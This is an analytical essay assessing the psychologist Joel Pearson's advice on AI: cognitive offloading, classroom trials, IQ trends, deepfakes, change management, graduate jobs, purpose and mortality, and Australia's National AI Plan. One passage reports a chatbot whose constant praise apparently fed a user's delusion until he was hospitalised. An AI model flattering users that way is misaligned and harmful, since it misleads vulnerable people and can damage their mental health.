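Pearson warns that asking AI every time can make it harder to think without it. Psychologists call handing a mental task to a tool cognitive offloading, and writing a shopping list is an everyday example. Pearson compares offloading to AI with lifting weights in a robotic exoskeleton. The motors do the lifting, so the wearer can train all day without getting stronger, and the weights feel heavier than before when she takes the suit off. After a day of outsourcing to AI, Pearson finds it unusually hard to start on a problem he can't outsource.

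Pearson says people should outsource as much of their thinking to AI as they can and immediately fill the gap with "juicier" problems, which are more complex, emotional or human. He likens the change to putting down the violin and conducting the orchestra. He thinks people who stopped outsourcing would fall behind, but he says they shouldn't treat AI as a holiday or retirement and should keep working until the thinking feels uncomfortable.

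His essay-writing example is more cautious. A student should do the hard part herself rather than hand in an essay written by AI. She should plan the structure, by hand if she likes, and work out what she can say that is new. She can then use AI to help with the wording, as a "spell check on steroids", or to get a sense of how a professor or a doctor might respond to her outline.

The exoskeleton analogy supports the student's method better than it supports upsizing. Someone who runs while a machine lifts her weights will be fit, but her arms will still weaken. A manager who lets AI write all her reports while she thinks about strategy may keep her mind busy and still get worse at writing. Conductors have usually spent years playing an instrument themselves. Wilby, the leadership coach, suggested regularly solving a problem or making a decision without AI. This protects a particular skill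 better than upsizing does, though people could do both.

Pearson accepts that some skills may not be worth protecting. He says people who drive by GPS navigate less well than they used to, but they may have learned more from podcasts while driving. He is a poor speller and doesn't much miss the skill. He is less sure about giving up writing, which some people consider essential to thinking.

Upsizing could also be tiring. The ABC programme described research at a 200-person American technology company, where AI let employees do more and work faster over eight months, but they worked longer hours and showed some signs of burnout. People get no rest if they fill all the time AI saves with harder problems. Pearson mentioned "brain fry" as a caveat in his UNSW talk but did not say how much upsizing is too much.

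### Does offloading weaken thinking?

Pearson told Dawson that much of the talk about "brain rot" began with a study at MIT. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 volunteers as they wrote essays. Some could use ChatGPT, some could use Google, and some had no tool. Frankel reports that connectivity between brain regions was lowest with ChatGPT and highest with no tool, and that ChatGPT users later found it harder to quote their own essays.

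Lower brain activity during a task doesn't prove that anyone's thinking has deteriorated. An exoskeleton rests the wearer's arms, but they lose strength only if they wear it for long enough. Kosmyna accepts that reduced activity doesn't necessarily mean people were less involved, so she also points to the trouble they had quoting their essays. That suggests they had taken in less of what they wrote. But remembering an essay is different from being able to think, and the sample was small, with 54 people in three groups.

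Her team also asked volunteers who had written an essay without any tool to write a second version with ChatGPT. Their connectivity stayed high. This fits Pearson's advice that students do their own thinking before turning to AI.

Other studies in Frankel's article found similar drawbacks. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun asked 1,100 people to research how to plant a vegetable garden and write a short piece of advice. Those who used ChatGPT wrote less and cited fewer facts than those who searched the web. Gerlich tested 666 people and found that those aged 17 to 25 relied more on AI and scored about 45 per cent lower on critical thinking than those over 46. The gardening result concerns a single task, and Gerlich's could reflect age, since critical thinking is still developing in adolescence.

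Classroom trials come closer to measuring what people have learned, and two from 2026 had opposite results. In Sierra Leone, teachers led eight weeks of lessons with Google's Gemini tutor, and maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (2026). That gain would move an average student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. The strongest students gained most. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...*, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sections of the same courses at an American university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

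The teachers may explain part of the difference, but the two groups of students also differed in age, country and subject. Given both trials, it is hard to say that AI weakens or strengthens learning in general. Pearson's claim that people who outsource all their thinking "will lose that skill set" may be true, but most people don't outsource all of it. Whether they lose skills seems to depend on which part of the work they hand over.

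Nobody appears to have tested upsizing. Lauren Richmond, a psychologist at Stony Brook University, told Frankel that offloading can free the mind for more complex tasks, which is half of Pearson's idea. Researchers could test the other half by having three groups use AI for the same work over several months. One group would rest in the time saved, another would take on harder problems, and the third would practise the original task without AI. All three would then do the original task and an unfamiliar one without AI. If the exoskeleton analogy holds, the group that took on harder problems would do well on the unfamiliar task and badly on the original one.

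### Will the next generation have a lower IQ?

In the UNSW talk, Pearson said that if people outsourced blindly to AI, even their IQ would "go down and down". He mentioned talk of a first generation of young people with a lower IQ than the previous generation, and said "that's never happened before".

Intelligence test scores fell in Norway long before chatbots existed. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, studied men called up for military service and found that scores rose for years, then fell among those born after the mid-1970s. The same decline appeared between older and younger brothers, so a change in which families were having children cannot explain it, and the cause was probably something in the men's surroundings.

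This could lend Pearson some support, because it suggests that the way people live can lower their scores within a generation. But a fall in today's teenagers' scores would not by itself show that AI was responsible. Researchers would first have to separate AI's effect from whatever was already lowering scores in countries such as Norway.

### Flattering chatbots and fake videos

Pearson advised his UNSW audience to open their chatbot's general settings and tell it not to be overly positive or encourage everything they say. He was responding to a woman whose neighbour's son had gone to hospital after talking to the chatbot Grok every night and coming to believe that Elon Musk was his friend. Pearson said constant praise is one way such delusions start. In his example, a user hears that he is the next Einstein, stays up all night working on his theory and becomes more convinced each time he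 asks the chatbot about it.

The instruction takes a minute and is worth giving, but Pearson offered no evidence of how well it works. Someone who enjoys the praise can delete the instruction, and someone who has already stopped sleeping needs a doctor more than a change of settings. For ordinary decisions, people can also choose not to reveal which answer they want. The executive could ask for the best case against the acquisition before saying she dislikes it.

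He showed the same audience two videos of himself and asked them to use their intuition to pick the fake. People voted for each, and both were fakes. He concluded that people should stop judging media by how real it looks and trust only what comes from a source that checks its facts. This is sensible, given how quickly the visible flaws in fakes disappear. But a forger can copy a broadcaster's logo, so it is safer to look for the story on the broadcaster's own site. The rule would also have people distrust genuine footage, such as a bystander's film of a police shooting, until a newsroom verifies it.

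Live calls need a different check because, Pearson says, people can now appear on Zoom or WhatsApp with someone else's face and voice. An employee who gets a video call from her boss asking for an urgent payment can hang up and call her boss on the number she already has.

Even knowing that a video is fake may not fully protect people from being misled by it. Pearson told Dawson that he had spent hours using OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 to make clips of himself collecting Academy Awards, climbing El Capitan and interviewing famous people. After watching them repeatedly, he sometimes wondered for a moment whether he had really done these things.

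## What does he ask of workplaces, educators and governments?

Pearson wants employers, educators and governments to share the work of preparing people for AI-driven change. Much of his advice is for individuals to follow on their own. The accounts clerk can practise box breathing and keep her skills sharp, but she doesn't decide how her company brings in AI, what universities teach or what happens to people who can't find work. Pearson's model for sharing the work is change management, the organised help that companies give staff when their way of working changes.

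### Change that doesn't settle

In *Joel Pearson on putting human first*, his December 2025 interview with Ross Dawson, Pearson listed the steps that most change-management models share. Managers explain why the change is happening, help people through their resistance, let them try things out, and carry on until the new way of working feels normal.

He told his UNSW Centre for Ideas audience that these models assume a company moves from A to B and then has time to settle. If the clerk's company replaces its accounting software, staff might train in March and know the system by June. With AI, the tool they learned in March may work quite differently by June, and by September it may do a task that one of them used to do. Pearson therefore wants companies to repeat the steps for as long as the changes continue. He also wants more emotional support than usual, because the stakes for people's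 mental health are higher. He told ABC News that companies should also give lessons and reorganise their data and tasks.

He hasn't said how long each cycle should last. The clerk's team might meet every three months to go over what the AI can now do, which tasks will change, who will get training and what the company hasn't yet decided. Knowing what is still undecided would at least spare the clerk from guessing.

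Public Health Foundation's *Change Management In the Chaotic AI Environment* (2026) also argues that AI is moving too fast for the older models but draws a different conclusion. It describes the Kübler-Ross change curve, seven stages that people go through before they accept a change, and suggests that workers may benefit from skipping the first four, which usually include shock and denial. It also warns that those who ignore AI's benefits may come to seem less vital. But people can't decide not to be shocked, and a frightened employee who hears this warning will probably hide her fear. Pearson's approach is more realistic because he expects distress and plans for it.

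However, his approach may be less new than he suggests. Prosci, a consultancy that sells change-management training, applies its existing ADKAR model to AI in *Navigating AI Adoption with ADKAR*. The model's five steps are awareness, desire, knowledge, ability and reinforcement, and a company could repeat them each time its AI changed.

### The 600 per cent claim

Pearson often cites a figure for how much managing change helps companies. In a panel discussion published as UNSW's *Karen Hao* (2025), he said that companies with management around a change are "600% more likely to be successful". He told Dawson that this compares a company that has help with one that has none.

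He didn't name a source on either occasion, but the figure probably comes from Prosci. Prosci (2014) announced that projects were "six times more likely to meet objectives" when organisations managed the human side of change effectively. Such a ratio can come from comparing projects with excellent and poor change management. In an earlier release, Prosci (2007) reported that 88 per cent of projects with excellent change management met or exceeded their objectives, compared with 17 per cent of those with poor change management, a ratio of about 5.2.

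Six times as likely is an increase of 500 per cent, not 600. A bigger problem is that Prosci compared excellent programmes with poor ones, so its figures don't show what a company would gain by getting help instead of none. The ratio also can't apply everywhere. If half of a company's projects already succeed, even perfect help could at most double its success rate.

The survey method adds further doubt. According to Prosci's *Research Process*, the company recruits respondents through online media and from the 90,000 members of its own learning centre. Many of them manage change for a living. Someone whose project failed may look back on its change management as poor, and well-run companies may be better at both managing change and finishing projects. Such a survey can show that people who run these programmes tend to see good programmes and good results together. To test whether the programmes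 cause the results, a large company could give some branches, chosen at random, help with managing change and compare them with the rest.

Figures from another consultancy, Bain, are very different. Its *Results Delivery* reports that only 12 per cent of major change efforts meet their goals, 68 per cent achieve less than they aimed for and 20 per cent fail completely. Success rates like these depend heavily on which projects a consultancy counts and how it defines success. Pearson told Dawson that "the same logic should hold" for a family or a whole nation, but surveys of corporate projects give little reason to expect a sixfold improvement in either.

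### Beginners in charge

Pearson wants leaders to adopt a beginner's mindset, which he calls by its Japanese name, *shoshin*. He told ABC News that they have a rare chance to "reshuffle everything", including how they work and what their business is for. This is hardest for people who have spent decades becoming the expert everyone consults. They may now have to ask whether their industry will exist in a few years, and he says they will need to let go of habits that have served them well.

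Wilby, the leadership coach, agreed that knowledge no longer sets leaders apart. But she said the worst thing a leader can do at the moment is "wobble", because the organisation will wobble too. A chief executive can admit without wobbling that she doesn't know what the company will look like in two years, if she also promises staff three months' notice of any job cuts.

A beginner's mindset is riskier when leaders apply it to other people's work. An executive who rethinks the accounts team's purpose from scratch may not know that a clerk there can spot a careless supplier. The executive should ask the clerk about her work before redesigning her job.

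### Helping companies without speeding up job losses

Pearson's worry that helping firms adopt AI would speed up job losses applies to his own advice. He thinks companies' poor use of AI has slowed the losses so far. If change management helps companies use AI well, it also removes that delay. The clerk could receive patient explanations and excellent training, teach the AI to handle the difficult invoices, and lose her job sooner than she would have in a badly run company.

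Pearson was advising large firms well before he had second thoughts. In April 2025, The Inner Chief listed Macquarie Group and Toyota among the companies he was helping to prepare for AI. Training that prepares staff for change can also speed up a company's use of AI, though the two aims are different.

He could make his help conditional, for example by working only with firms that agree to retrain staff or move them to other jobs before laying anyone off. He mentioned no such condition in his 2026 talk or interview. Without one, companies have strong reasons to cut staff. In the UNSW Centre for Ideas talk, he described a chief executive who sees rivals replace staff with AI, their share prices rise and their bosses collect bonuses. He called replacing people "a choice", but said executives make it under "immense pressure".

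### What he tells students

Pearson tells worried students to carry on with their studies and use AI as much as they can without getting into trouble with their university. He also wants them to think like owners. He expects large companies to shrink, and firms of two, three or five people to do work that once took thousands. Someone who has practised running her own projects could start work even if no one was hiring. He suggests looking for "sommelier style" jobs, which depend on conscious human experience, as wine tasting does.

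In December 2025 Pearson told Dawson that it was hard to know how far AI explained the layoffs and the fall in graduate jobs. He sounded more certain in his 2026 UNSW Centre for Ideas talk, saying that companies were not hiring new people, particularly graduates, and that graduate-level unemployment was starting to rise in America and Australia. He gave no figures, and employers may also hire fewer graduates for other reasons, such as a weak economy.

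Starting a company is a risky answer to this problem. Azoulay, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, found that the founders of America's fastest-growing new firms were 45 on average when they started them, and that experience in the same industry made success more likely. AI may since have made it cheaper for young people to start a business, but they would still lack the contacts and savings that people build up over ten years of work. Entry-level jobs, where many would have gained their experience, are also shrinking in number. Pearson admits that ownership is "easier said than done", and ABC's presenter wondered how a nation of freelancers would get mortgages.

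Practising ownership while studying is much safer than relying on it for an income. A student who builds a booking system for a local dentist may learn a lot even if nobody uses it, and she can still apply for jobs afterwards.

Employers could also protect first jobs. When a human resources worker asked how graduates would gain experience, Wilby said she hoped companies would keep developing junior staff even where it made little financial sense in the short term. Dawson has designed a way to rework entry-level jobs so that people develop judgement sooner. *The First-Rung Problem* (2026), a policy brief, proposes that governments require companies to preserve career ladders. These ideas address the shortage of first jobs directly, whereas Pearson mostly asks students to adapt to it.

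### Project-based courses

Pearson has been pressing UNSW to include more projects in its courses, so that students can experience being fully responsible for something. They could use any AI or robots they needed. He thinks the projects would also help students discover what motivates them, since few people find their purpose on the first try.

Such courses would need a way to tell what the student had done herself. If AI designed the dentist's booking system and wrote all the code, a working system would be weak evidence of her ability. At the 2025 panel, Mimi Zou, who teaches law at UNSW, worried that AI was undermining critical thinking and suggested closed-book exams. A teacher could let the student build the system with AI, then ask her to explain, without AI's help, why she stored patients' details as she did and what would happen if two people booked the same appointment.

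Pearson is more cautious with his own children. According to Money magazine, they are six and eight, and he and his wife homeschool them. At the 2025 panel he said they didn't know what AI was. He wants them to learn how to learn. That is consistent with telling university students to use AI heavily, but he hasn't said at what age children should start using it.

### Purpose and a basic income

Pearson thinks money alone would not be enough in response to mass unemployment, though some people expect governments to introduce a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He says people also need purpose, meaning and competition, and that a life without them would resemble early retirement, which he considers dangerous.

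He told ABC News that studies link having a purpose in life with a drop in deaths from all causes of "about 140%". Deaths can't fall by more than 100 per cent, but he then corrected the comparison, saying that people who lack purpose are about 140 per cent more likely to die. The number probably comes from *Association Between Life Purpose and Mortality Among US Adults* (Alimujiang, Wiensch and colleagues, 2019), a study of 6,985 Americans over 50. Those with the least purpose died at 2.43 times the rate of those with the most, which is 143 per cent higher. Those with the most purpose therefore had a death rate about 59 per cent lower than those with the least.

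This is one of the larger estimates. The review *Psychological well-being as part of the public health debate?* cites a meta-analysis in which people with more purpose died at 0.83 times the rate of those with less, which means the death rate was only about 20 per cent higher among people with less purpose. Pearson mentioned only the larger estimate, though the two studies may have drawn the line between high and low purpose differently.

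Illness may also explain part of the link. A woman with serious heart disease may give up her choir and volunteering, report less purpose, and die sooner because of her heart. In *The importance of baseline health in linking life purpose to longevity*, Sias and Turtle (2026) found that, among 5,953 Americans aged 50 or over, the link became much weaker when they measured health more thoroughly and left out people already seriously ill. But *Sense of Purpose in Life and Subsequent Physical, Behavioral, and Psychosocial Health* reports that people with the most purpose were still less likely to die over four years after the researchers allowed for earlier health and earlier purpose. Purpose may well protect people, but probably by much less than Pearson's figure implies.

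His claim that retirement is "really bad for your health" has a similar problem, because many people are already ill when they retire. Researchers can avoid this by comparing people whose pension rules let them retire at different ages, but their results conflict. In *Retirement effects on health in Europe*, Coe and Zamarro (2011) found that retiring improved people's health. In *Fatal Attraction?*, Kuhn, Wuellrich and Zweimüller (2010) found that access to early retirement raised the risk of an early death among Austrian men in manual jobs, but not among women. The effect probably depends on what people give up by retiring and what they do next.

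None of these studies tested a basic income, and people who receive one can still work. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *There will be a growing sense that life is becoming more luck-driven*, one contributor to a 2026 collection of expert essays argues that a guaranteed income would let people train for longer, take risks and "start something new". This is close to what Pearson wants. If the clerk lost her job, a guaranteed income would make it easier for her to start a bookkeeping business, because she could pay the rent while looking for customers. The payment could also give her time to find a purpose, though Pearson is right that it would not provide one itself.

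### Lottery winners

Pearson uses lottery winners to argue that even good change can ruin people's lives, so everyone will need help on the way to an AI utopia. The best evidence on lottery winners suggests otherwise. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Large-prize winners were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had not won large prizes, and the difference showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

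Some winners do fare badly, and an average can hide them. But the study gives no reason to think that sudden wealth usually ruins people, and it makes an income without work look less dangerous than Pearson suggests. The case for helping the clerk rests on the loss she is facing, so it doesn't depend on whether winners need help too.

### The national AI change plan

In March 2026 Pearson told ABC News that he and his colleagues had written a "national AI change management plan". Searches found no published copy, so outsiders can judge it only from what he has said. Money magazine reports that he has spent two years briefing politicians and arguing for a national framework.

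He gave his fullest description at the 2025 panel, where he said that if he were in government, he would begin with advertising to explain what AI is and isn't. People would then learn to use it, try it out and commit to some kind of roadmap. He also mentioned retraining, and told Dawson that the plan would need to run for 10 to 20 years. He thinks the government also has security reasons to act, because anxious people are more open to conspiracy theories and foreign influence.

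In Intersticia's *AI* (2025), a blogger who had attended the panel took up Pearson's challenge to prepare Australia and drafted policies. They include training politicians and public servants to understand digital technology, and taxing technology companies to pay for support and education. Pearson's published remarks contain no comparable list of who would do what, or who would pay.

Australia released its National AI Plan in December 2025. The plan aims to capture AI's economic opportunities, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe, according to the government's media release, *National AI Plan*. The government committed A$29.9 million to an AI Safety Institute and said workers and unions would help shape how the country adopts AI. The release covers skills and training but doesn't mention mental health or how people will cope with uncertainty, the gap Pearson wants to fill.

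Others see different gaps in Australia's National AI Plan. The computer scientist Armin Chitizadeh said in the University of Sydney's *Australia's National AI Plan released* (2025) that the plan included some money to address risks but did not make them a priority. The SDA, the union for retail, fast-food and warehouse workers, called the plan "a start" in *AI For All of Us* (2026) but argued that leaving so much to the market would hurt workers first. The closest support for Pearson comes from the Australian Psychological Society, which asked the government in *Peak psychology body urges consideration* (August 2025) to draw on psychologists' knowledge of how people respond to change.

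A national plan also differs from a corporate one in a way that Pearson has not addressed. A company's managers decide what will change and use change management to help staff adapt, but citizens in a democracy can reject the change itself. Pearson describes resistance as the main obstacle to change, but it sometimes leads to better decisions. At the same panel, the journalist Karen Hao described how protests in Tucson, Arizona, led the city council to suspend a data-centre project and consult residents first. A government should listen to such protesters rather than use change management to calm them.

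### Who carries the burden?

Critics of resilience advice argue that it makes individuals responsible for a problem they did not create. Another essay in the 2026 collection, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *No amount of individual resilience can compensate for a system structurally tilted*, makes this objection. Its author warns that if most of the gains from AI go to the owners of capital, many workers could lose their jobs without enough income support or retraining.

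Like Pearson, Hutson (2026), who leads work on human-centred AI at Lindenwood University, wants people to become more tolerant of ambiguity. But he predicts widespread failure if societies treat resilience as "an individual burden". He estimates that about 30 per cent of people see AI as a threat to their existence or identity and refuse to retrain, and says many others could not afford to stop earning while they retrained. He therefore calls for temporary income support combined with retraining, on the scale of governments' response to COVID-19.

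Pearson agrees that individuals can't manage this alone. He wants governments to act too, and offers his psychological toolkits as one part of a national effort. But most of what he asks of governments is also about helping people adjust to AI. An information campaign might help the clerk understand why her job was disappearing, but it would not pay her mortgage while she retrained. When a member of the UNSW Centre for Ideas audience asked about the power of American AI companies, Pearson worried that the money earned by AI agents doing Australians' jobs would leave the country. He mentioned a possible local AI tax but did not say whether he supported one.
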